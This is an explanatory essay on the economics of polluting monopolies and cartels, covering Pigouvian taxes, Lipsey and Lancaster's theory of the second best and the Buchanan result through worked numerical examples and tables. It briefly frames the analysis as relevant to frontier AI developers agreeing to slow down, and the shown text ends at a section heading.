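# Can a monopoly or cartel raise welfare when production harms others? The second-best argument and frontier AI

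## Externalities, market power and the theory of the second best

Suppose a factory is the only seller of its product, and its smoke dirties the town downwind. Economics textbooks treat the smoke and the lack of rivals as separate market failures. Customers do not pay for the harm the smoke does, which pushes sales too high, while the lack of rivals lets the factory charge a high price, which pushes sales too low. If a government broke the factory up into competing firms, the price would fall, and both sales and smoke would rise. The town could end up worse off than under the monopoly, and so could society as a whole, counting customers, owners and neighbours. The question is when that happens, and what a government should do about one failure when it cannot fix the other.

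The claim that market power can raise welfare in such a market is called the Buchanan result, after the American economist James Buchanan. It is a special case of the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. If each advance in frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day) puts the public at some risk, an agreement among rival developers to slow down might help the public for the same reason that the factory's monopoly might help the town.

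### Costs that the price leaves out

A negative externality is a cost that a seller's activity imposes on people who are neither its buyers nor its sellers, and that the price leaves out. The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou gave the idea its classic treatment in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). As Medema (2020) recounts in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, Pigou argued that when one person serves another for pay, third parties may suffer, and nobody can make the seller compensate them. Buyer and seller cannot solve this by rewriting their contract, because the harm falls on someone outside it. Pigou concluded that the state had a case for intervening, most obviously by taxing harmful activities and subsidizing helpful ones (with "bounties"). A tax meant to make the seller bear the cost of the external harm is called a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax.

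Suppose that demand for the factory's product follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. At a price of 100 dollars nobody buys, and each dollar off the price sells one more unit. Each unit costs the seller 20 dollars to make (the private cost) and does 30 dollars' worth of damage in the town (the external harm, d). The social cost of a unit is therefore 50 dollars.

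Suppose first that many firms make the product. Competition drives the price down to 20 dollars, and people buy 80 units. The buyer of the 70th unit values it at 30 dollars, but supplying it costs society 50. Every unit past the 50th is likewise worth less to its buyer than it costs society, so competing firms overproduce by 30 units. A single firm can do little about this, because if it charged 50 out of regard for the town, it would lose its customers to rivals charging 20. The shortfall between worth and social cost grows from nothing at the 50th unit to 30 dollars at the 80th, and it adds up to ½ × 30 × 30 = 450 dollars. Economists call this a deadweight loss, meaning value that a market could have produced but that nobody gets.

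The best output in this example is 50 units. The town still suffers 1,500 dollars of damage at that output, but buyers value the product enough to make it worthwhile. Stopping production altogether would be a worse mistake than leaving competition alone.

### Why a single seller holds back

Now suppose one firm owns the whole market. It has market power, the ability to hold price above the cost of the last unit, because its own sales move the price. The gap between price and that cost is called the markup. At a price of 60 dollars, the firm sells 40 units and takes in 2,400 dollars. To sell a 41st, it must cut the price to 59 dollars for every buyer, which brings in 2,419 dollars. The extra unit would add 19 dollars of revenue and 20 dollars of cost, so the firm stops at 40. This is called output restriction, which means producing less than competing firms would in order to raise the price.

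Without the smoke, the firm would reduce welfare by leaving unsold 40 units that people value at more than the 20 dollars each costs to make. The deadweight loss would be ½ × 40 × 40 = 800 dollars.

Once the damage from the smoke is counted, the monopoly leaves society 400 dollars better off than competition does. Of the 40 units that the monopolist leaves unsold, the last 30 are worth less than their social cost, so going without them saves society 450 dollars. The other ten, the 41st to the 50th, are worth more than their social cost, and losing them costs society 50 dollars. The result depends on the size of the harm: with damage of 10 dollars a unit instead of 30, the same monopoly would leave society 400 dollars worse off.

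Society as a whole gains from the monopoly, but buyers lose. Consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have paid minus what they did pay, falls from 3,200 dollars under competition to 800 under the monopoly. The firm's profit rises from zero to 1,600, and the damage in the town falls from 2,400 to 1,200. Buyers therefore lose 2,400, while the owners gain 1,600 and the neighbours 1,200. Total welfare, which is consumer surplus plus profit plus any tax revenue, minus harm to outsiders, rises by 400.

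A competition authority that considered only buyers would see a loss. The Buchanan result is about total welfare, which counts a dollar the same whoever holds it. Total welfare therefore rises here even if the owners are rich, the buyers are poor, and nobody compensates anyone. The only benefit to buyers is less smoke, if they breathe it.

### The theorem of Lipsey and Lancaster

In the example, one fault partly cancels another. Lipsey and Lancaster asked what happens in general when an economy has a fault that nobody can remove. An economy is efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and economists had long worked with a list of conditions for efficiency. The best known is that every price should equal marginal cost, the cost of the last unit. Economists call the outcome that meets every condition the first best. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is that if one condition cannot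 be met, the best outcome still possible, called the second best, generally departs from the other conditions too.

Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the analogy of a cook who has no chocolate for a chocolate cake. The cook should not follow the rest of the recipe, because the steps made sense together. It is better to buy a cake or make something else.

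Lancaster illustrated the economic reason with a three-sector economy in which one sector is competitive, another is a monopoly that nobody can alter, and the government sets the price in the third. He showed that the government should generally set its price above marginal cost, rather than equal to it, which is the textbook rule.

Suppose the monopoly that the government cannot control sells gas at 60 dollars a unit that costs 20 to produce, and the government sells electricity that also costs 20. If electricity is priced at 20, some households use it only because gas is so expensive. If the government raises the electricity price to 21, a household that buys less electricity and spends the money in the competitive sector loses at most a dollar of value on each unit. A household that switches to gas creates a gain of nearly 40 dollars a unit, because at the margin gas is worth 60 to its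 buyer and costs 20 to produce. So if even a few households switch to gas, the government should price electricity somewhat above cost. Pricing electricity at cost would be right only if gas were also priced at cost.

The theorem gives no general direction for the departure. *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarises Lipsey's own contribution to the 1956 article, which concerned tariffs. A small country makes one good, imports two others, and cannot change its tariff on the second import. If people use the first import together with the home-made good, its tariff should be higher than the fixed one. If the first import is a substitute for both other goods, its tariff should be lower than the fixed one, though still above zero. If people use the two imports together, the country should subsidise the first.

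The theorem therefore implies that we cannot judge welfare by counting distortions. A second distortion may offset the first, as the monopolist's markup offsets the effect of the smoke, or make the harm worse. If the government subsidised a product that competing firms already produced too much of, for example, output would rise further above 50 units and the damage would increase. Lipsey notes that removing a distortion is sure to help only in an imaginary world that has just the one. His later paper, *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), states that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context.

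Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued in 1965 that the theorem does not apply where parts of the economy do not affect one another. Lipsey accepts the logic but doubts that it matters much, because he knows of few cases, if any, in which anyone has demonstrated such a separation. In the factory example, the gain of 400 dollars assumes that there are no other distortions in the markets where the lost buyers spend their money instead. If they switch to a substitute whose production emits more smoke, the gain may disappear.

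Lipsey also doubts that anyone can calculate a second best for a whole economy, because real economies have too many distortions to model together. He recommends looking for improvements case by case, using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement. He thinks the problem is harder where firms compete by innovating, because they choose their research without knowing the odds of success, and nobody can say which allocation of effort was best until the results are in.

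The polluting monopolist is, in theory, an easier case than most. Both distortions affect the same quantity in a single market, and their directions are known, though their sizes are not. The pollution makes output too high, and the markup makes it too low.

### What Buchanan argued in 1969

Buchanan approached this market through the rule of Pigou's followers, which was to tax each unit by the amount of harm it does to outsiders. In the competitive version of the example, a tax of 30 dollars raises each firm's cost per unit from 20 dollars to 50. The price rises by the same amount, people buy 50 units, and total welfare rises from 800 dollars to 1,250, the most this market can yield.

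The same tax lowers welfare when it is applied to the monopolist. The firm already sells fewer units than would be best, and the tax raises its cost to 50 dollars per unit, so it cuts sales from 40 units to 25 and charges 75 dollars. Total welfare falls from 1,200 dollars to 937.50, even after counting the tax revenue and the cleaner air. The tax that would bring this firm to the right output is lower than the harm per unit, and with these numbers it would have to be a subsidy.

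Buchanan made the general point in "External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure" (*American Economic Review*, March 1969). External diseconomies are negative externalities. He summarized the point, which he called elementary, in a footnote to his book *Cost and Choice* (1969). Under competition, one can plausibly defend a corrective tax "within certain limits", but without competition such a tax "may do more harm than good". In the same footnote, he thought it likely that economists' habit of treating external harm as objectively measurable came in part from Alfred Marshall and Pigou, who developed the idea of externalities with firms that harm other firms, and tacitly assumed competition.

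He was criticizing the rule that the tax should equal the harm whatever the market structure, not recommending monopoly. His argument gives a reason to hesitate before taxing a polluter that already restricts its output, but it does not by itself justify merging competing polluters into one firm. In the example, a merger that cuts output from 80 units to 40 does raise welfare. But the case for such a merger needs further assumptions, including that the merged firm pollutes as much per unit as the separate firms did and that no new producer enters to sell the missing units.

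The note is part of Buchanan's long-running criticism of the habit of answering every externality with a tax. In *Externality* (1962), Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine argued that an external effect does not by itself justify intervention. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure II* explains why: some external effects remain even when no further bargain could make both parties better off, as with the 1,500 dollars of damage that remains at the factory's best output. Also in 1962, in *Politics, Policy, and the Pigovian Margins*, Buchanan examined the government that was supposed to correct externalities. He wrote that the belief that moving an activity from the market to politics will reduce externalities holds only under "highly restricted assumptions about human behaviour in modern political systems".

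Even so, Buchanan did not oppose charging people for the harm they do. Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail*, cites a 1952 article in which Buchanan proposed that drivers pay for the congestion they impose on each other. Buchanan expected them to pay willingly, and Marciano finds the same belief in voluntary payment throughout Buchanan's work on externalities up to the mid-1960s.

*Cost and Choice* also doubts that officials can measure the harm, which they must do to set the tax. In Buchanan's example, smoke dirties a housewife's laundry. She has never had the chance to buy cleaner air, so nothing she does reveals what it would be worth to her, and he thought any estimate "almost wholly arbitrary". He granted that harm to firms is easier to measure because the added costs appear in their accounts. The objection also applies to the result named after him. The monopoly raises welfare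 when damage is 30 dollars a unit and lowers it when damage is 10, so anyone who defends a monopoly on these grounds also needs an estimate of the harm.

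## When a monopolist's restriction of output raises welfare

In the factory example, monopoly leaves society better off than competition only if each unit harms outsiders by more than 20 dollars, half the monopolist's markup.

Buyers value the Qth unit at 100 − Q dollars. It costs 20 dollars to make and does d dollars of harm, so it adds 80 − d − Q dollars to total welfare. Adding up these contributions over every unit sold gives total welfare, W:

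W = (80 − d)Q − Q²/2

The price does not appear in the formula because a higher price transfers money from buyers to the seller. It affects welfare only by changing how many units people buy.

W rises with output up to 80 − d, the best output, and falls after that. Competing firms sell 80 units and a monopolist sells 40, whatever the value of d, because none of these firms pays for the harm. W is therefore 3,200 − 80d under competition and 2,400 − 40d under monopoly. It is higher under monopoly by 40d − 800, which is positive when d is above 20.

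The monopolist sells 40 fewer units than competing firms would. Buyers would pay almost 60 dollars for the first of these units, about 40 more than it costs to make, and about 20 for the last, which equals its cost. Because demand is a straight line, buyers would pay an average of 20 dollars above cost. Not selling these units therefore costs buyers and the seller together an average of 20 dollars per unit and saves outsiders d dollars per unit.

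The table gives total welfare in dollars at four levels of harm.

| Harm per unit (d) | Best output | Welfare at best output | Welfare under competition (80 units) | Welfare under monopoly (40 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 2,450 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 40 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 70 | 10 | 50 | −2,400 | −400 |

When d is 40, the harm per unit equals the monopolist's markup. The monopoly price of 60 dollars is then the price competing firms would charge if they had to pay for the damage, so the monopolist's output maximizes welfare. If competing firms don't pay for the damage, it equals buyers' entire gain, and the net benefit is zero.

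When the harm per unit, d, is above 40 dollars, even the monopolist sells too much. Above 60 dollars, total welfare under monopoly is negative, so society would do better with no market at all. Selling a few units would be better still as long as d is below 80 dollars. From 80 dollars up, the best output is zero, because even the buyer willing to pay the most, 100 dollars, can at best just cover the 20 dollars of cost and the harm.

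A monopoly can therefore improve on competition and still be worse than a ban. When each unit does 70 dollars of harm, the monopoly saves society 2,000 dollars compared with competition, and a ban would save another 400. The monopolist chooses 40 units because of demand and its own cost, however bad the smoke gets, so that output is right only by coincidence.

Someone who doesn't know d can still use the comparison to judge a monopoly. The advantage of monopoly, 40d − 800, is linear in d, so its expected value depends only on the average of d. If the harm is equally likely to be 10 or 50 dollars, the average is 30 and the expected gain from monopoly is 400 dollars. But there is an even chance that the harm is 10 dollars, in which case monopoly costs society 400 dollars.

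### The general formulas

Let demand be P = a − bQ, where a is the most any buyer would pay and b is the fall in price needed to sell one more unit. Let c be the unit cost. The same steps give these results.

| | General formula | Factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Output under competition | (a − c)/b | 80 |
| Output under monopoly | (a − c)/2b | 40 |
| Monopoly markup | (a − c)/2 | 40 |
| Best output | (a − c − d)/b | 80 − d |
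| Monopoly beats competition when d is above | (a − c)/4 | 20 |
| Monopoly output is exactly right when d equals | (a − c)/2 | 40 |
| Monopoly is worse than no market when d is above | 3(a − c)/4 | 60 |
| Best output is zero when d reaches | a − c | 80 |

None of the four thresholds depends on the slope b. The slope affects how many units people buy, and so how much money is at stake, but not which arrangement is better. That depends on the size of the harm relative to a − c, the most that any unit can be worth above its cost. If buyers came to value the factory's product more, and a rose from 100 to 180, the harm would have to exceed 40 dollars instead of 20 before monopoly beat competition. A harm of 30 dollars, which favoured monopoly before, would then favour competition.

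The rule of half the markup also holds when marginal cost rises linearly with output. *Monopoly + Negative Externalities*, a set of exam notes, gives an example in which the Qth unit costs 10 + Q dollars to make. Competing firms sell 45 units, while a monopolist sells 30 at a markup of 30 dollars. The monopolist's output is exactly right when the harm per unit is 30 dollars, and monopoly beats competition when the harm is above 15 dollars, half the markup.

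### How many firms are best

In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot modelled markets with a few sellers by letting each firm choose its own quantity while taking the others' quantities as given. Suppose there are n equal firms in the factory example. When total output is Q, the price exceeds cost by 80 − Q. A firm that already sells q units earns that markup on one more unit, but selling it lowers the price of its other q units by a dollar each. The firm therefore stops expanding when q equals 80 − Q. Each firm sells 80/(n + 1), which is also the markup, and total output is 80n/(n + 1).

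Welfare is highest when the markup equals the harm per unit. With n firms and harm of d dollars per unit, this happens when n = 80/d − 1. The best number of firms is seven when the harm is 10 dollars, three when it is 20 and one when it is 40. At 20 dollars, monopoly and competition both give welfare of 1,600, while three firms produce 60 units and give the maximum of 1,800. The formula rarely gives a whole number. At 30 dollars it gives 1.67, and two firms do slightly better than one, with welfare of about 1,244 compared with 1,200.

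Whether a cartel, meaning separate firms that agree to act as one seller, raises welfare depends partly on how many firms it replaces. Suppose it includes every firm in the market and cuts output to 40 units. Total welfare peaks at an output of 80 − d and falls at the same rate on both sides, so of any two outputs the one nearer the peak is better. If the cartel replaces a large number of competing firms, it raises welfare when the harm is above 20 dollars. If it replaces three firms, which were producing only 60 units, it raises welfare only when the harm is above 30. With two firms the threshold is about 33. So anyone who defends a cartel among a few large firms by comparing it with textbook competition is using the wrong baseline.

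These thresholds assume that the cartel makes its 40 units as cheaply as competing firms would. Its costs may be higher if low-cost members cut back while high-cost members keep producing. Asker and colleagues (2024), in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, count this as a cost of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and weigh it against the harm that OPEC's restriction avoids. In the factory example, if the restriction raised the average cost of the remaining 40 units by x dollars, the harm would have to exceed 20 + x for society to gain.

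Limiting the number of firms can raise welfare even when production harms no one. Amir (2002) found that in Cournot markets with economies of scale, where a firm's average cost falls as its output grows, welfare is highest with a finite number of firms. Suppose the factory emits no smoke but each firm must spend 100 dollars to set up. Three firms are then best, because a fourth would add only 72 dollars of value. If each unit also causes 20 dollars of harm, the best number is two.

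A monopoly can raise welfare by saving a second firm's set-up costs, and this gain is easily mistaken for a benefit of restricting output. Schoonbeek and de Vries (2008), in *Environmental Taxes and Industry Monopolization*, modelled a polluting monopolist and a rival that can enter the market for a fixed cost. The government chooses an emission tax, and a high enough tax keeps the rival out. In their numerical example, the price is 10 − 2Q, production costs nothing and entry costs 2. When the harm per unit of output is 4.05, welfare is 6.85 with two firms and 6.67 with one. When the harm is 4.20, welfare is 6.41 with two firms and 6.45 with one, and the government and the monopolist both prefer to keep the rival out.

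In that model, monopoly yields higher welfare than two firms when pollution is heavy enough, but only because society saves the cost of a second firm's entry. With two firms, the tax brings output to the best level, while the monopoly produces too little. Heavier pollution makes the second firm's extra output worth less, and at some point that output no longer justifies the cost of entry. A cartel of firms that have already entered does not save that cost.

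We can infer little from the number of firms unless we also know how they compete. If two identical firms compete on price and either could supply the whole market, each will undercut the other until the price is 20 dollars, and together they will sell the same 80 units as a hundred firms would. Chen and Karney (2025), in *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination*, use Cournot's model for energy firms and treat n as an index of competition that need not match the actual number of firms. They defend this choice with David Kreps and José Scheinkman's result that firms end up with the same outputs as in Cournot's model if they first build capacity and then compete on price. That sequence fits power plants and refineries, but it fits a product that anyone can copy at no cost much less well.

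A government that knew the best number of firms could reach it by charging firms to enter. Rennes School of Business' *Too Many or Too Few*, which is about firms that exploit a common resource, describes a licence fee that firms pay before they start. Firms enter until their expected profits only just cover the fee, so a higher fee means fewer firms. In the factory example with 20 dollars of harm, each firm earns 400 dollars if there are three firms and 256 dollars if there are four, so any fee between those amounts lets three firms in and keeps the fourth out.

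*Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* reports that when polluting firms can enter freely, combining a licence fee of this kind with a tax set below the harm can give higher welfare than a tax alone, even one set above the harm.

### Who gains and who loses

The next table splits the change from competition to monopoly between the groups, for any level of harm.

| | Competition | Monopoly | Change |
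|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers (consumer surplus) | 3,200 | 800 | −2,400 |
| Owners (profit) | 0 | 1,600 | +1,600 |
| Outsiders (harm) | −80d | −40d | +40d |
| Total welfare | 3,200 − 80d | 2,400 − 40d | 40d − 800 |

Buyers lose 2,400 dollars from the restriction whatever the value of d, so an authority that counts only buyers will always object to it. An authority that counts buyers and owners but not the neighbours will also always object, because the two groups together lose 800 dollars. Either authority could approve of the monopoly only if it counted the neighbours too.

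Part of the harm may fall on the buyers themselves, as members of the public who breathe the same air. Even if they suffered all of it, halving output would spare them 40d dollars, and they would come out ahead only if d were above 60. But once d reaches 60, the monopoly is no better than having no market. So whenever monopoly is better than both competition and no market, buyers are worse off than under competition.

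The owners could not fully compensate the buyers out of profit, either. They gain 1,600 dollars, which is 800 less than the buyers lose, and the neighbours would have to pay the rest. With 30 dollars of harm, the neighbours gain 1,200 dollars, so they could pay the 800 and still be 400 better off. No such payment happens in practice, so the case for the restriction depends on how much one cares about each group.

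The threshold can reflect that judgement. Suppose a dollar of profit counts as only a fraction w of a dollar received by anyone else, perhaps because the owners are already rich or live abroad. Monopoly then beats competition when the harm d exceeds 60 − 40w. This threshold is the familiar 20 dollars if profit counts in full, 40 if it counts for half, and 60 if it counts for nothing. It is also 60 if the firm spends its whole profit on winning and defending its position, for example by lobbying, because that money then benefits nobody.

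A tax can reduce output without letting the owners keep the money from the higher price. The textbook chapter *Pollution* describes a competitive newsprint industry that sells 100 units at a price of 3, with harm of 1 per unit. If the government limited each firm's production so that total output fell to the best level of 80, buyers would bid the price up by the amount of the harm. The firms would gain from the higher price just as members of a cartel would. A corrective tax raises the price by the same amount but sends the money to the treasury. In the factory example with 40 dollars of harm, a tax of 40 on competing firms would produce the monopolist's output at the monopolist's price, and the 1,600 dollars would go to the public.

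### Curved demand, rising harm and separate prices

Real demand is seldom a straight line. If the harm per unit is constant, the monopolist's output is right when the harm equals the markup, whatever the shape of demand. But the shape does affect when monopoly beats competition, because the harm must exceed the average gap between what buyers would pay for the units the monopolist withholds and what those units cost to produce. That average is half the markup when demand is a straight line, but it can differ for other shapes.

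Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in price always cuts sales by about 2 per cent, so the demand curve is steep at small quantities and flat at large ones, and that competing firms still sell 80 units at 20 dollars. A monopolist would charge 40 dollars and sell 20 units. Buyers valued the 60 unsold units at an average of only 6.67 dollars above cost, because many were worth little more than they cost. Monopoly therefore gives higher welfare than competition once the harm per unit exceeds 6.67 dollars, a third of the monopolist's 20-dollar markup.

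If demand is instead concave, the harm must be larger for the monopolist's restriction to raise welfare. Suppose the price is 100 − Q²/80. Competing firms again sell 80 units at 20 dollars. A monopolist sells about 46 units at a markup of 53 dollars, and the restriction raises welfare only if the harm per unit exceeds about 29 dollars, a little more than half the markup.

Whether monopoly raises welfare also depends on how harm grows with output. A river may absorb a little waste easily and a lot of it badly, so that each unit does more damage than the last. Suppose that total damage is Q²/4 dollars. Competing firms, who sell 80 units, then do 1,600 dollars of damage, the same as they would at a constant 20 dollars a unit. With constant harm at that level, welfare was the same under monopoly and competition. With rising harm, the monopolist does only 400 dollars of damage, because halving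 output removes the most harmful units, and total welfare is 2,000 dollars, against 1,600 under competition.

Average harm can also overstate the case for restriction. Suppose that each of the first 30 units does 60 dollars of damage to a lake, after which the lake is dead and further units do no more. The 40 units that the monopolist leaves unsold would have done no damage, even though the average harm at the monopolist's output is 45 dollars a unit. Total welfare is 1,400 dollars under competition and 600 under monopoly, and no output gives more than the competitive one. The comparison should therefore use the harm that the unsold units would have done, because an average over everything the industry produces can mislead in either direction.

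These examples all assume that the seller charges everyone the same price. A monopolist that could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay would have no reason to restrict output and would sell all 80 units. The neighbours would breathe as much smoke as under competition, the buyers would get no surplus, and the owners would collect 3,200 dollars.

Few sellers can go that far, but many charge different groups different prices. Chen and Karney report that in 2019 the average American household paid about 90 per cent more for electricity than the average industrial user. Part of that gap reflects the cost of delivering power to homes. In their model, a policy affects welfare through the output restriction, the difference in prices between groups and the pollution. The first two effects often work in opposite directions when environmental policy becomes stricter. The average markup of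 such a seller is a poor guide to how much output it is holding back, because it restricts output more for one group than for the other.

### An application to cars

Asch and Seneca's *Monopoly and external costs* (1976) applied second-best theory to the car industry. According to Chen and Karney, the paper derived the tax that would bring a polluting monopolist's output to the efficient level when demand and cost are linear, as in the factory example. With the factory's numbers, that tax is zero when the harm is 40 dollars and positive when the harm is greater. When the harm is smaller, the government would have to pay the firm to produce more.

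To apply this to a real industry, an economist has to measure the markup, and economists disagree about how to do that. *The Evolution of Market Power in the US Automobile Industry* estimates the margins on new cars from prices, market shares, vehicle characteristics and surveys of what buyers would have chosen instead. Its estimates differ from those produced by the methods and data in recent macroeconomic research, and it finds that car buyers have become noticeably better off over time. Because the threshold is a fraction of the markup, two economists who agree about the damage that cars do could still disagree about whether carmakers' market power raises welfare.

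The harm is also hard to measure, because cars last for years and do most of their polluting while people drive them. If a high price deters someone from buying a new car, that person may keep driving an old one. Suppose a new car would do 5,000 dollars of damage over its life and the old car, if kept, would do 4,000 over the same years. Not selling the new car then prevents only 1,000 dollars of damage. If the old car pollutes more than the new one would, a carmaker that restricts output leaves buyers worse off and increases pollution.

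## Corrective taxes when the seller has market power

Tolerating a monopoly is an indirect way to reduce smoke. A government that can measure the harm can tax it instead, so the case for the monopoly depends on how well a tax would work. Buchanan showed that a tax equal to the harm can be the wrong tax when the seller already restricts output.

### The right tax on a monopolist

Suppose the government charges the factory t dollars for every unit it sells. One more unit brings the firm about 100 − 2Q dollars of revenue and costs it 20 + t. The firm expands until the two are equal, at Q = 40 − t/2, so every two dollars of tax removes one unit. The best output is 80 − d. Setting 40 − t/2 equal to 80 − d gives the right tax:

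t = 2d − 80

When the harm is 20 dollars a unit, the right tax is minus 40 dollars, so the government should pay the polluter 40 dollars for each unit sold.

Barnett (1980), in *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly*, gave the general rule that if smoke rises in step with output, the right tax is the external harm of a unit minus the firm's markup at the best output. The markup is the price minus the firm's own cost per unit, including the tax. In the factory example, a monopolist's markup in dollars equals the number of units it sells, which is 80 − d at the best output. The right tax is therefore d − (80 − d), or 2d − 80. Rudik points out in the lecture notes *Non competitive output markets* that when buyers hardly react to price, the markup is large and the right tax is far below the harm.

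Buchanan's warning also holds when the harm is 20 dollars per unit instead of 30. A tax of 20 dollars per unit makes the monopolist cut output from 40 units to 30, which lowers total welfare from 1,600 dollars to 1,350. The highest possible welfare is 1,800 dollars.

| Harm per unit (d) | Right tax | Welfare, monopoly without tax | Welfare, tax equal to the harm | Welfare, right tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
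| 20 | −40 | 1,600 | 1,350 | 1,800 |
| 40 | 0 | 800 | 600 | 800 |
| 50 | 20 | 400 | 337.50 | 450 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 150 | 200 |
| 70 | 60 | −400 | 37.50 | 50 |

A full tax helps only if the harm is large enough relative to the markup, as Asch and Seneca showed. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* recounts their result and then derives a formula for a partial tax. In the factory example, the full tax raises welfare only if the harm exceeds about 53 dollars, a third more than the monopolist's markup of 40 dollars. If the harm is between 40 and 53 dollars, a small enough tax raises welfare, but the full tax lowers it.

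Several firms can also have market power. With n equal firms in Cournot's model, each firm's markup is smaller than a monopolist's, and the right tax is d − (80 − d)/n. When the harm d is 20 dollars, the right policy is a subsidy of 40 dollars with one firm, no tax or subsidy with three, and a tax of 19.40 dollars with a hundred.

When firms differ, the best tax can even exceed the harm. Simpson (1995), in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly*, showed this for a market with two sellers. Suppose that both can make the product for 20 dollars a unit, but one does not pollute, while each unit from the other does 18 dollars of damage. A pollution tax shifts sales to the clean firm, which had been limiting its output even though buyers valued additional units at far more than they cost to make. The best tax is 28 dollars per polluting unit, but it raises total welfare only slightly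 above what a tax equal to the harm achieves, to 2,408 from about 2,402. With no tax, welfare is 2,364. Simpson doubted that anyone could establish which special case a given industry fits, and concluded that a tax equal to the harm may still be the best practical rule.

### The same price, with the money in different hands

When the harm is 40 dollars a unit, an untaxed monopoly and competing firms that pay a tax of 40 dollars a unit both sell the best output, 40 units at 60 dollars each. A government could also reach that output with a cap, by auctioning 40 permits that each allow the holder to sell one unit. With only 40 units on sale, the price would be 60 dollars, so firms with costs of 20 dollars a unit would bid up to 40 dollars for a permit. The table compares these arrangements and a cap whose permits the government gives away.

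| | Competition, no policy | Monopoly | Competition with a tax of 40 | Competition, auctioned cap | Competition, free permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Price | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Buyers | 3,200 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Owners | 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Treasury | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Outsiders | −3,200 | −1,600 | −1,600 | −1,600 | −1,600 |
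| Total welfare | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

The 1,600 dollars is the gain from scarcity, which comes from the 40 units that people still buy at 40 dollars more than before. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, observed that these buyers' loss equals the monopolist's extra revenue. Under a tax or an auction, the public could use that money for schools, lower taxes or compensation for the town.

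Scarcity creates such a gain only if the limit raises the price. In an example from CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, banana plantations pollute fishing grounds and sell at 400 dollars a ton. A cap that cuts output from 80,000 tons to 38,000 does not change the price, so the plantations lose the profit on the tons they no longer sell. CORE Econ also notes that a government may struggle to set the right quota for each plantation if they differ in size. Auctioning permits avoids that problem because the firms that can use them most profitably outbid the others.

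The tax, the monopoly and the cap stop being equivalent when conditions change. Suppose demand grows, so that the most anyone would pay rises from 100 dollars to 120 while the harm per unit stays at 40. The best output is now 60 units. The tax leads to that output, the monopolist sells 50, and the cap holds output at 40 until someone changes it. Total welfare is 1,800 dollars with the tax, 1,750 with the monopoly and 1,600 with the cap. But if damage rises steeply past some point, the cap is safer, because a tax lets output grow with demand. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice between a tax and a cap depends on how steeply the harm and the benefit of an extra unit change with output. If instead the harm per unit rises from 40 dollars to 60, the government can raise its tax or withdraw permits, but the monopolist has no reason to cut back.

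A government that leaves a monopoly in place can still recover much of its profit. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe taxes on profits above an ordinary return, which a firm can earn through unusual market power. If the government took three-quarters of the factory's 1,600 dollars in profit, the firm would still sell 40 units, because the output that maximizes its total profit also maximizes the quarter it keeps. Such a tax transfers part of the gain from restricting output to the government and leaves output unchanged.

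### Two faults and one tax

So far, the firm could reduce smoke only by selling less. A single tax can then correct both distortions, because both affect only the quantity sold. Rudik shows that once the firm can also choose how much smoke each unit makes, one tax cannot in general set both the quantity and the smoke per unit correctly. This is a case of the Tinbergen rule, that a government needs as many instruments as there are distortions to reach the best outcome.

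Suppose a filter costing 10 dollars a unit removes all the smoke, which otherwise does 20 dollars of harm per unit. Welfare is highest, at 2,450 dollars, when filters are fitted and 70 units are sold. An untaxed monopolist sells 40 units without filters, and welfare is 1,600 dollars. If the government taxes the smoke from each unit at 20 dollars, the monopolist fits filters to avoid the tax. Its cost rises to 30 dollars a unit, it sells 35 units, and welfare rises to 1,837.50 dollars. The remaining loss comes entirely from the markup. To remove it, the government would have to pay the firm 70 dollars for each unit sold while still taxing its smoke. Competing firms would reach 2,450 dollars with the smoke tax alone.

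This works only if the tax falls on the smoke. Plott's *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* (1966) criticized the habit of taxing the product instead. A tax of 20 dollars on each unit sold gives the monopolist no reason to buy filters, and welfare drops to 1,350, the kind of loss Buchanan warned about. His warning is therefore much weaker where the tax falls on smoke and firms can clean up cheaply. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann estimated in 1984, using representative values, that the gains from less pollution would typically far exceed the losses from a polluter's reduced output.

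Market power can also leave the wrong plants running. *A Pricing Mechanism to Jointly Mitigate Market Power and Environmental Externalities* (2021) gives an example using a model of an electricity market. The best plan runs one generating unit at full capacity because its total cost, including pollution, is low. Competing firms and firms with market power both favour another unit, which is cheaper only if pollution is ignored. The firms with market power also generate less electricity than is best, but this does not correct the choice of plant. The paper proposes a combined tax and subsidy to address both problems.

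It is hard to persuade a legislature to subsidize a monopolist's output. In the version without filters, when the harm is 20 dollars a unit, the right subsidy would cost the treasury 2,400 dollars and raise the firm's profit from 1,600 to 3,600. Ino and Matsumura (2020), in *Optimality of Emission Pricing Policies Based on Emission Intensity Targets*, propose a less conspicuous policy. The government sets a target for emissions per unit of output and taxes only the emissions above it, at a rate equal to the harm. In their model this reaches the best outcome even when firms have market power, because each extra unit sold brings an extra tax-free allowance. Suppose each unit of output does 50 dollars of damage and the firm pays the tax on only 40 per cent of its emissions. It then pays 20 dollars a unit, the right tax in the table above. The target serves as a second policy instrument, and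 the government has to know the markup to set it. When the harm is below 40 dollars a unit, even a complete exemption is not enough, and the scheme would have to pay the firm.

### When the tax is missing or too low

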